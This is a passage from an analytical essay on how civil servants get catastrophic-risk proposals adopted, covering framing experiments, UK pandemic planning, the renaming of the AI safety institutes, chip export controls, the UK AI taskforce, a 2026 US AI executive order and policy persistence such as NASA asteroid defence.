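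Presentation also affected these judgements. In a warm-up question about temperature, people gave more weight to new figures when they saw more detail about how the figures were spread. But the evidence itself mattered too. Respondents divided real money between programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw an estimate one percentage point higher gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the total, while those who saw a wider range of uncertainty gave them 8.4 points less.

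A larger and newer experiment compared the effects of wording and substance directly. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American city and county employees pairs of hypothetical programmes and asked which, if any, they would recommend. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Stating the large effect as a percentage change, instead of in percentage points or statistical units, added more than 10 percentage points. A rise from 2 percent to 3 percent is an increase of one percentage point, or 50 percent, and an official who reported only the second figure would be accurate but might mislead readers.

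Some of the changes tested in this experiment made little difference, including how the cost was expressed and how good the evidence was. Employees were only 2.2 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme that researchers had tested in a randomised experiment than one that rested on focus groups, a difference that could be due to chance. Less than 1 percent of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and most were managers or front-line staff in local government, so the exact figures may not hold in a national ministry.

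The experiment closest to AI policy measured attention from legislators' offices. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Compared with a message about the organisation's background, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and a story raised it by 34 percent. Legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic descriptions of AI, and the researchers add in a summary published by LSE, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), that this was true regardless of party. Engaging with an email does not show that a legislator would support a law. The result may also be out of date. American AI policy at first appeared bipartisan, but Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2025) use it in *How New Issues Become Polarized* to study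 how parties come to divide over a new issue.

### Planning for influenza

Each wording in the experiments applied to only one question, but a government that writes a description into its plans may keep it for a decade. To prepare for emergencies, British officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and plan for it. Before Covid-19 they had one scenario for pandemic influenza and another for emerging infectious diseases, which included coronaviruses such as SARS. The 2017 edition of the National Risk Register, the government's public list of serious risks, put deaths from pandemic influenza at up to 750,000 and deaths from an emerging infectious disease at up to 100. Officials who relied on those figures would have spent the money on influenza.

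*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) examines the UK's pandemic preparations from June 2009 to January 2020. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and the report covers the first part of its work. That part drew on more than 200 witness statements and 68 witnesses, according to *UK Covid-19 public inquiry* (2024), a briefing from NHS Providers, which represents English health service trusts. The central finding, given in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, is that planning for influenza had left the country inadequately prepared for the pandemic that came. Hallett criticised officials for concentrating on influenza alone and not considering other pathogens such as coronaviruses, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

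The influenza scenario affected which preparations seemed worth making. The government's 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that a new influenza virus would spread whatever anyone did, so it dealt mainly with treating the sick and coping with the dead. Planners who expect this have little reason to build a system for testing millions of people, tracing their contacts and isolating them. Such a system might have been much more useful against a coronavirus that spread more slowly than influenza but that people could catch from someone without symptoms.

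The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, later acknowledged in the register that officials had assumed a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease. They were partly right, since hospitals need extra beds and protective equipment in either case. The Inquiry also blamed confused responsibilities and a failure to act on the lessons of past exercises, among other things. Even with a better scenario, the country would still have been in trouble because its stockpiles had been neglected.

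Hallett's findings are therefore strong evidence that a planning category can direct preparation for years, but weaker evidence about what one official could have done. Many departments and scientific advisers accepted the influenza scenario. An official who proposed a broader one in 2015 would have had to persuade them to reconsider an assumption that simplified everyone's work, before anything had gone wrong.

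The Cabinet Office has since replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario. In the earlier edition of the register that explains the change, Cabinet Office planners describe a respiratory disease with no assumed route of transmission, which kills 2.5 percent of people with symptoms and causes an emergency lasting at least nine months. The current edition came out on July 14, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says this edition gives priority to planning for future pandemics, including unknown pathogens or "disease X". The government rates the impact of such a pandemic as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 percent, and assumes that up to half the population could have symptoms.

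This improves on planning for one virus, but the scenario still assumes specific numbers. If half of about 69 million people fell ill and 2.5 percent of them died, around 860,000 people would die. If an engineered virus made as many people ill but killed a quarter of them, more than eight million would die, and too few people might be willing to run the power stations and drive the food lorries. Planners who prepare for the official scenario could be as unready for that as their predecessors were for Covid-19. Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of them, which would address this weakness better than giving the same scenario a more careful name.

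The register, the public version of a classified assessment, also affects people outside Whitehall. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is aimed at people who plan for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary groups, so what officials include in it can influence what a hospital supplier or a water company prepares for. In the 2023 edition, officials listed artificial intelligence among "chronic" risks, which develop over years, and left these to a separate assessment. This suits the slow effects of AI on jobs or public trust, but a sudden attack using AI would be much more like the emergencies in the main register.

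### Two institutes change their names

In February 2025 the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in 2023 to test advanced AI models, became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on security risks, such as people using AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. It would also work with the Home Office to start a team on criminal misuse, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

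That June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to work with companies on voluntary standards and to test models for risks involving cyber-attacks, biology and chemical weapons. Its staff would also assess foreign AI systems and try to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad.

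The new names may well have protected the institutes' work. Kyle said that the British institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, which is safety research by almost any definition. The American institute had been in greater danger. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office, and the institute's director left a few weeks later. Yet the renamed centre went on testing models, and in September 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic said that its staff had helped them find weaknesses in their systems. If it had kept "safety" in its name, it might not have survived long enough to do this.

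There is also a good case that the names narrowed the work. Kyle explicitly ruled out a focus on bias. In the United States, the magazine Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for outside scientists working with the institute no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, and included a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". When the renamed centre evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models that September, it measured how easily attackers could misuse them and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The measure of narratives may be worth having, but it has more to do with rivalry between states than with catastrophe.

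These views are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. Research on biological weapons and cyber-attacks already looked like security and did well under the new names, while research on discrimination did not and lost its place. The most doubtful case is an AI system that causes harm without any attacker, because "security" usually suggests an enemy. Judging by the Alignment Project, British officials were able to include this problem, but it will probably always need more explaining in an institute whose partners are police and intelligence agencies.

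Neither case can show how much the words themselves mattered, because the American administration changed its priorities and the name at about the same time, while the British government was trying to stay close to the American government. Politicians announced both changes, and there is little public evidence about what career officials advised. They may have suggested the new names to save their programmes, or they may have been told to use them.

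### Borrowing a more familiar problem

People who advocate preparing for rare catastrophes often advise linking them to mainstream concerns. For example, few ministers will want to hear that a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. An official worried about this might have more success asking for money to protect the food supply against extreme weather or to make the country less dependent on imports.

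The experiments give this advice some indirect support. Spohn and colleagues found that local officials were 5.4 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme that could use existing processes, and 8.9 points more likely to recommend one with favourable rather than unfavourable politics. A proposal that fits a current budget and a popular cause ought to benefit from both effects.

But officials who describe one risk as if it were another may also get the other risk's remedies. Money for extreme weather will tend to go to flood defences and drought-resistant crops, and neither helps much when there is too little sunlight. The country might instead need food stores, a rationing plan and ways of producing food without ordinary crops. Officials who had already paid for "food resilience" could believe they had dealt with the problem. The influenza plan went wrong in much the same way,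 because people assumed that preparing for a familiar disease would also cover an unfamiliar one.

In 2010 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization introduced "climate-smart agriculture", an approach meant to produce more food, adapt farming to climate change and cut farming's emissions. In *Strategizing beyond boundaries*, Faling (2019) studied how policy entrepreneurs (people who invest time and reputation in promoting a policy change) won support for the idea in a global alliance and in Kenya. They used what she calls patchwork framing, and deliberately kept vague what the term covered so that organisations with different interests could join.

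They succeeded in getting policies made, and Faling credits the term "climate-smart agriculture" with helping to focus discussion and create new initiatives. It also let organisations keep their differences and rebrand what they were already doing. Although people often presented climate-smart agriculture as a radical transformation, she concludes that it was a small but significant rearrangement of existing policies. This is a decent result for someone who wants modest improvements. But the vagueness that attracted partners could also let them leave out an unusual measure, which is a problem for someone who thinks nothing else would work in a catastrophe.

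An official can reduce the danger by describing the policy in familiar terms but writing the unfamiliar requirement into it. A food programme could have to show that it would still feed people after a year of poor sunlight, and a plan for respiratory disease could include a test against a virus that spreads some other way. This makes the proposal harder to get approved, since a treasury official will ask what the extra requirement costs and why it is there. Under the Civil Service Code, the official proposing it would have to answer honestly and mention the rare catastrophe she had hoped to leave out.

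## How do officials reach the people who decide?

Even a well-worded proposal fails if the person who could approve it never reads it. Access is the ability to get information or advice to that person in time to affect the decision. Most officials have to send their papers through a chain of colleagues, any of whom can delay them. A few work close enough to a minister or president to deliver their papers directly.

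### The submission and the private office

In the UK the usual channel is a submission, a short paper that asks a minister to decide something. An official working on DNA screening would say what decision she wants and by when, set out the options and recommend one. A more senior official, often a deputy director, has to clear the submission before she sends it. Finance staff check the cost, lawyers check whether the minister has the power to act, and the press office may advise on how to announce the decision. Special advisers and the permanent secretary often receive copies.

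Any of these people can stop or delay a submission. If the lawyers find that the minister has no power to require screening, the official may have to weaken her proposal. A deputy director may just say that this is a bad month to raise it, which can be harder to overcome than a refusal because the official has no decision to challenge.

The submission then goes to the private office, a small team of civil servants who manage the minister's papers and diary. Private secretaries choose what the minister reads each evening and what can wait, and they send unclear papers back. They cannot decide for the minister, and they tell the department what the minister decided. But on a busy day, the order in which they put the papers may determine which ones the minister reads properly.

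*Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises donors, recommends making allies of gatekeepers and schedulers as well as people with ideas. An official in London could do this by ringing a minister's private secretary to ask what the minister is worried about and when she will have time to read.

### Agreement between departments

According to the Gray Center (2024), a research centre at George Mason University, a proposal that affects several American agencies goes up through a series of committees. At the lowest level, special assistants to the president meet agency representatives whose posts do not need Senate approval. Deputy heads of agencies meet at the next level, and cabinet secretaries and senior White House aides meet at the top. If the president has to decide, staff send a decision memo or arrange a discussion.

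According to one report cited by the Gray Center, the Obama administration made 95 percent of its key national security decisions before they reached the top committee, largely because Tom Donilon, the national security adviser, pushed to settle them early. If other administrations work similarly, an official may achieve more by getting a paragraph into an early draft than by briefing a cabinet secretary. A career official can do this by writing the papers or by briefing whoever represents her agency at the meetings.

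Any agency can withhold its agreement, which sends the dispute to more senior people with less time for it. British ministers likewise have to agree on policies that affect several departments, either in a Cabinet committee or by letter, and the Treasury can hold up anything that costs money. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, announced in November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This should make it easier to get an AI proposal to him, though it also gives other ministers a regular chance to object.

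### Science advisers

A science adviser can skip several of these steps. The UK's Government Chief Scientific Adviser can speak to the prime minister directly, and most departments have a chief scientific adviser. In the US, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. An official whose superiors have no time for a technical risk may find that one of these advisers understands it at once. But advisers don't run regulators and control little money. The prime minister or president can stop asking for their advice, and departments can be slow to act on it.

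Patrick Vallance was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023 and later became science minister. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) recounts that in November 2024 he brought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to a meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet. Hassabis had discussed existential risk with Rishi Sunak in 2023, but he told Starmer's ministers how AI could bring growth and make government more productive. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" from ministers who had just discovered how hard their jobs were.

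Few policy officials get to address the cabinet. An official advising caution the following week would have been writing to ministers who had just heard a Nobel laureate offer a solution.

### Who has the document on their screen?

Much of the practical advice on access comes from Tom Kalil, a political appointee who worked in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama. He was deputy director for policy at OSTP under Obama, and he describes his White House work in *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017).

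In Statecraft's interview *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil argues that policymakers "do things with words", much as a priest marries a couple by pronouncing them married. They write one document to set out and make a decision, and another to carry it out. The document may be an executive order signed by the president, a notice of proposed rulemaking from a regulator, or a request for proposals from a funding agency. Someone who wants a change should therefore work out which document has to be written or edited, and find out who "has that document on their screen". When people asked Kalil how he got a line into the State of the Union address, he said that he had talked to the speechwriter, though the hard part was getting to know the speechwriter beforehand.

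Kalil also warns against documents that nobody uses to make decisions. New staff at OSTP often wanted to write a report on gaps in federal research. They would hold workshops, draft the report, get every agency to clear it, and put it online, but the gaps would remain. An official who worries about engineered viruses could easily spend a year this way. By contrast, the congressional aide in Nathan and Hyams's study changed a few words in a directive that allocated money.

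Kalil also advises making it easy for people to agree. When he wanted John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, to press a cabinet secretary, he drafted the email for Holdren to send. The guide from Renaissance Philanthropy, which Kalil now runs, suggests working backwards from fixed dates such as the president's budget or the annual defence bill. It also lists questions a busy policymaker will ask, including who would have to approve each option and what might go wrong.

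A career official can copy some of this, but Kalil had advantages she lacks. Agencies knew he was calling from the White House. A junior official in the Department of Energy who called the president's speechwriter would probably have to explain herself to her superiors. Many of the initiatives Kalil lists also gave people something they wanted, such as money for robotics research or authority for every agency to support prizes of up to $50 million. Renaissance Philanthropy itself says that a small effort is most likely to succeed when a proposal provokes neither ideological opponents nor entrenched interest groups. A rule that makes companies delay a product will often provoke both.

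### Borrowed staff and who pays for them

An official can also gain access by moving temporarily to an office that already has it. Much of the US National Security Council's staff is on loan from other departments. A career official who goes there may write the papers for a committee whose decisions she previously only heard about. But her department can refuse to release her, and the White House can send her back.

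Universities and some non-profit organisations can also lend staff to federal agencies, and keep paying their salaries, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. If an agency had no expert to work on an initiative and no budget to hire one, Kalil would offer to find someone at no cost to the agency, provided it supplied a desk and a phone.

Fellowships offer a regular way to reach decision-makers. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who know about AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Renaissance Philanthropy, congressional fellows receive stipends from their sponsoring organisations but count legally as temporary employees of Congress. The office decides whether to take a fellow and what work to assign. In a small office with no other specialist,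 a fellow might draft questions for an AI hearing within weeks.

Critics say that donors use these programmes to buy access. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through Horizon, for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared it was steering policymakers' attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. That December, Politico reported that technology companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had funded AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, so donors to these programmes have quite different interests.

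Horizon replied that its funders do not choose the fellows or their placements, and that fellows answer to the offices they work in. Supporters add that Congress badly lacks technical knowledge and that lobbyists will supply it if nobody else does.

This is a fair answer to the charge that donors give fellows orders. It is a weaker answer to the milder complaint that donors affect what an office has time to think about when they pay for specialists in one subject and not another. An office with a free expert on AI and none on housing will probably do more about AI. Whether that is bad depends on how neglected AI was before, and there seems to be no study comparing offices that had a fellow with similar offices that did not.

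Many of the claims in favor of fellowships come from people who run or fund them. For example, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot gave advice on the podcast *Doing Big Things in Policy* (2026) alongside Kumar Garg, who was Kalil's deputy at OSTP and founded Renaissance Philanthropy.

Britain has a similar fellowship, funded by a company. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* announced that AI fellows would spend a year in government, with $1 million from Meta provided through the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows build tools for tasks such as planning road repairs, so they have less chance than a congressional fellow to influence the rules for AI companies, though they may well get to know the officials who write them.

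### The chip export controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department imposed controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that the policy stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips there. The controls also restricted what American citizens and green card holders could do for Chinese chipmakers, and some companies had to suspend work in China immediately, according to Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

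The officials behind the controls could act under existing law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allowed the government to restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and it exempted such rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. Under the foreign direct product rule, Commerce could also control some chips made abroad with American technology. If the controls had needed a vote in Congress, chip companies would have had much longer to organise against them.

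*Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a magazine feature based partly on interviews with people involved, describes how the idea reached the Commerce Department. Alan Estevez, who had spent most of his career at the Defense Department, became under secretary of commerce for industry and security in the spring of 2022. He says he soon began hearing from White House officials, including Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who met him over breakfast.

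Matheny and Chhabra understood both the technology and the government. Matheny had directed IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Chhabra had also worked at the centre, where researchers studied how much China depended on foreign chipmaking equipment. Matheny and Chhabra could therefore bring a specific weakness to Estevez, who ran the bureau with the power to act on it.

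The White House and Commerce still had to negotiate. Estevez remembers the White House wanting to restrict more items than Commerce, which is supposed to promote economic growth. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* reports that several former officials considered Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination central to getting the strategy adopted. He also had strong support from Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, whom Ambrose describes as an architect of the controls.

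All of these people were political appointees, although Estevez had earlier been a career official. The rule was highly technical, and career staff in his bureau probably drafted much of it and worked out which chips it should cover, but these accounts contain little about them. The case is good evidence that a few well-placed people with expertise and an existing legal power can move quickly, but weak evidence about what career officials can start. Former colleagues may also remember a man's determination more easily than the circumstances that helped him.

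Opinions differ on what the controls achieved. Two months later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that the administration had got their scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had recruited Estevez, later called export controls mere "speed bumps" for China.

Nvidia's lobbyists struggled in Washington after 2022, but by 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was bypassing the bureaucracy and making deals directly with President Trump, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

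### From a taskforce to the prime minister's office

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Sunak and his technology secretary appointed Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth was a technology investor who had just published a warning about the race to build "God-like AI". The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the international summit.

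Sunak made the main decisions with advice from people outside the civil service, but career officials had important jobs in carrying them out. Ollie Ilott, who had led the domestic policy side of the prime minister's private office, became the taskforce's director. Jonathan Black, a senior civil servant, prepared the summit with Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur.

Ilott's previous job probably helped, because a private secretary learns what a prime minister will agree to and who else has to be consulted. The taskforce also needed people who understood the models, and few career officials did. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, played a leading role in establishing the institute and building its research capability, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She was later its chief technology officer and the prime minister's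 adviser on AI, so the institute could reach him through her, with little need for a submission. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 but stayed as the institute's vice-chair.

The institute started work quickly, partly because companies voluntarily let it test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute has been highly effective, finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting technical staff despite lower pay than in industry. But its head still has no legal power to make a company share a model, unlike Estevez, who could forbid Nvidia to sell a chip. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that the institute's access is under threat.

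In July 2026 Burnham moved AI policy closer to himself. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) reported that his government abolished the science and technology department as a separate body and created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) says that the taskforce reports to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the head of the civil service, Antonia Romeo. Its chair, Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The taskforce also took over responsibility for the renamed AI Security Institute.

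In August the government put Ilott in charge of the taskforce's work, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Ilott, a career official who had directed the 2023 taskforce, was now running the unit at the centre of government as a director general, the rank just below permanent secretary. But the unit's remit is mainly to spread AI through public services and increase growth, so officials who want to talk about catastrophic risk have to compete for attention with colleagues in the same unit.

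They got that attention in November. The institute's directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated November 29. The next day he read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also announced the Cabinet committee and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027.

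Officials rarely see a prime minister repeat their words in public a day later. But Burnham had other reasons to act that week. The day before the date on the letter, he had spoken to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A cyber-attack had also just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and he said AI tools had enabled it. The letter may have changed his mind or given him an authoritative way to say what he already thought. One of the two people who wrote it, Henry de Zoete, was also not a typical career official. He had been Sunak's adviser on AI.

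Both the warning and the institute depend on political support. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burnham also asked the institute to publish the letter. If he had preferred to keep it private, the Civil Service Code would have prevented officials from releasing it themselves.

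### One phone call in May 2026

In the spring of 2026 White House staff prepared an executive order on advanced AI models, partly because Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in software. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it. The staff had negotiated for months and consulted industry executives, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. They had also briefed David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March.

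Sacks at first signalled that he could accept the draft order. The night before Trump was due to sign it, he objected that a voluntary system might become compulsory in practice. In the morning he rang Trump without telling the staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which draws on other outlets' reporting. Trump cancelled the ceremony when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had not expected the cancellation and were unhappy, according to Mint.

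Reporters relied heavily on unnamed officials for this story, and parts of it are disputed. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump and helped change his mind. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only after the cancellation, as Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* notes. Sacks's call appears in all the main accounts, and Wiles reportedly told others that it was what persuaded Trump.

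Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It asks companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* calls the 30 days a compromise and treats the episode as a sign of how much influence technology leaders keep after they leave government. It also notes that they no longer face the ethics rules that limit officials' conflicts of interest.

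It is less clear that Sacks caused the shorter period. He reportedly objected that testing might become compulsory, and the draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing. Companies had been pushing for 14 days, so the 30-day period could easily have come from bargaining with them.

The staff had drafted the order, as Kalil recommends, and had consulted the people who seemed likely to object, but they could not stop someone outside government from reaching the president first on the morning it mattered. Much of their work survived, though. They already had a text to revise when Trump was ready to sign, and the order he signed still told agencies to ask developers for their most capable models before release.

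## What does persistence achieve?

The White House staff who lost their executive order on AI in May 2026 had a text ready when they got a second chance in June. Officials who work on rarer dangers may wait decades for a first chance. Some keep pressing a proposal through several changes of government and repeated refusals, and a few eventually see it adopted. It is harder to say how much of the result they caused, because a disaster, a law or an interested president usually helped.

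### Waiting for a policy window

The best-known account of why waiting can work comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, perhaps because of an accident or a bad set of figures. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and changes of leader. A policy window is a short period when change is possible because a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide.

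Some policy windows open on a known date, such as the day a law expires or a budget is due, and others follow a disaster. They tend to close quickly because people decide they have dealt with the problem, attention moves on, or a sympathetic minister leaves.

A proposal has to be ready before a crisis creates demand for it. Suppose someone uses mail-order DNA to make a dangerous virus, and the minister wants something to announce by Friday. An official who has already settled the cost with the Treasury and the legal powers with the lawyers can offer her a rule on screening DNA orders. If nobody has done that work, the minister may announce a review or adopt whatever proposal another department has ready. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues say that one requirement for success is having a solution available before drawing attention to the problem.

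A little arithmetic shows why long service might matter for rare events. If a window has a 5 percent chance of opening in any one year, the chance that at least one opens within *n* years is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a policy window has a 5 percent chance of opening each year, an official who stays three years has a 14 percent chance of being there when one opens. The chance rises to 40 percent over ten years and 64 percent over twenty. The 5 percent is invented, and real windows do not open at random like this. The same person may not need to stay either, since a department that kept the proposal up to date could hand it to whoever held the post when the window opened.

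Bad proposals can get through too. Petridou and colleagues cite an account of how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after September 11 to make the case for invading Iraq. Kingdon's theory is hard to test, because people usually identify a policy window after a policy has passed, and they can explain any failed campaign by saying that no window opened.

Kingdon did not think career officials set the agenda very often. He found that they had more influence over which alternatives politicians considered, and more still over how policies worked in practice. He counted long service among their main resources, along with expertise and their relationships with Congress and interest groups. An official who can't create an opportunity for policy change may therefore still affect which proposals are adopted when one arises.

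### What the reviews of policy entrepreneurs count

Researchers drawing on Kingdon have spent four decades studying policy entrepreneurs like those who promoted climate-smart agriculture. Mintrom's *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* lists tenacity as one of their five typical attributes, along with ambition, credibility, sociability and "social acuity" (skill at reading other people). He describes tenacity as continuing to work towards a goal even when it seems nowhere in sight. His examples of the five attributes include John F. Kennedy, Gandhi and Martin Luther King, none of whom was a civil servant who needed a manager's approval.

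*Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* (Edri-Peer, Silveira and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies of front-line staff, such as teachers, social workers and health professionals, who had tried to change policy. It compared them with an earlier review of 229 studies of policy entrepreneurs in general. All 15 studies described networking inside government, and nearly all described staff looking for a solution and framing the problem. About three-quarters mentioned social acuity and two-thirds mentioned persuasion, but only a quarter mentioned building trust.

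They also found three strategies that they considered distinctive of front-line officials: learning from agencies elsewhere, seeking approval from superiors, and "consistency over time". The last is their term for long-lasting leadership, which an official can provide by staying in the job or passing the work to a competent replacement. Front-line staff have an advantage here because they generally outlast political appointees.

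The idea of consistency over time rests mainly on Gwen Arnold's case studies of officials responsible for protecting wetlands in American states. In one state, the people behind a new approach chose capable successors before they left, and it survived. In another, the successor could not hold the supporters together and the approach died. So the work may have to continue, but the same person may not have to stay in the job. This matters a good deal in national ministries, where staff turnover is often high.

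These reviews count how often researchers mention a quality. Social acuity appears in 73 percent of studies, but that figure does not show how often officials who have it succeed, or whether they succeed more often than their colleagues. Evidence from local government bears a little more directly on results. Among 98 published cases of local policy change, about a third took three to five years and another third took six years or longer. Success was more common where people worked in teams and where they wrote the change into rules or routine practice. These are correlations, and teams may form more easily around ideas that were already likely to succeed.

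Persistence can also do harm. *Policy entrepreneurship across boundaries* (Faling, Biesbroek and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 51 studies of people who worked across policy areas or levels of government, as someone working on AI or biotechnology usually must. The reported consequences included stronger opposition, more competition over who should lead, and higher costs. An official who raises the same subject for years may also help her opponents prepare their responses.

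### Asteroids, 1994 to 2022

Lindley Johnson was a US Air Force major with a background in tracking objects in space when he became interested in asteroids. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Defenders of the Planet*, he arrived at the Air Force's staff college at about the time astronomers discovered a comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, heading for Jupiter. In early 1994 he published a paper on how to deflect an asteroid or comet long before it could reach Earth. People were sceptical, and Johnson remembers that the subject still had "a bit of a giggle factor". That July the comet hit Jupiter and left marks that lasted for months. Johnson made the case again at a space congress the following April, in *Preparing for Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 1995), to an audience that had now seen such a collision.

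He then worked at Air Force Space Command, where he argued for closer cooperation with NASA. In 2003 he retired from the Air Force and joined NASA as a civilian. Three years later he was still the agency's only senior manager working on near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. He urged his superior, Jim Green, to fund an asteroid search using the space telescope WISE. Its scientists were studying more distant objects and had been discarding the data on asteroids. Green found the money in 2010.

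NASA eventually gave Johnson an office, the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, founded in January 2016 (Johnson 2023, *NASA Planetary Defense Program*). In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, to test whether a collision could change the moon's path. The crash shortened the moon's orbit by about 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. According to NASA's *Lindley Johnson*, the agency's observation programme has found more than 36,000 near-Earth objects since Johnson became its manager, over 94 percent of all those known.

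Green told Smithsonian magazine that funding for finding and tracking these objects had risen more than tenfold in a decade, to nearly $50 million a year, mainly because of Johnson's advocacy. Green was in a good position to know, but he was also praising a colleague.

But other people and events also contributed. In 1998, when Johnson was still in the Air Force, Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of asteroids at least a kilometre wide. In 2005 it extended the search to asteroids of 140 metres. The Obama administration was keen on the subject. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, which helped the cause more than briefings could. The next year NASA's inspector general criticised the agency for running a fast-growing programme through a single executive with little supporting structure, which gave NASA another reason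 to create an office. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University designed and built DART.

The WISE search is probably the result most clearly attributable to Johnson, because he specifically requested it and his superior agreed. He has a weaker claim to the office and to DART, which had other powerful sponsors. The second law suggests that legislation alone doesn't explain the rest, since Congress never provided enough money for the 140-metre search and Green expected to miss the 2020 deadline. Johnson could cite the legal duty, but someone still had to keep pressing for action on it.

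### The American pandemic plan, 2005 to 2007

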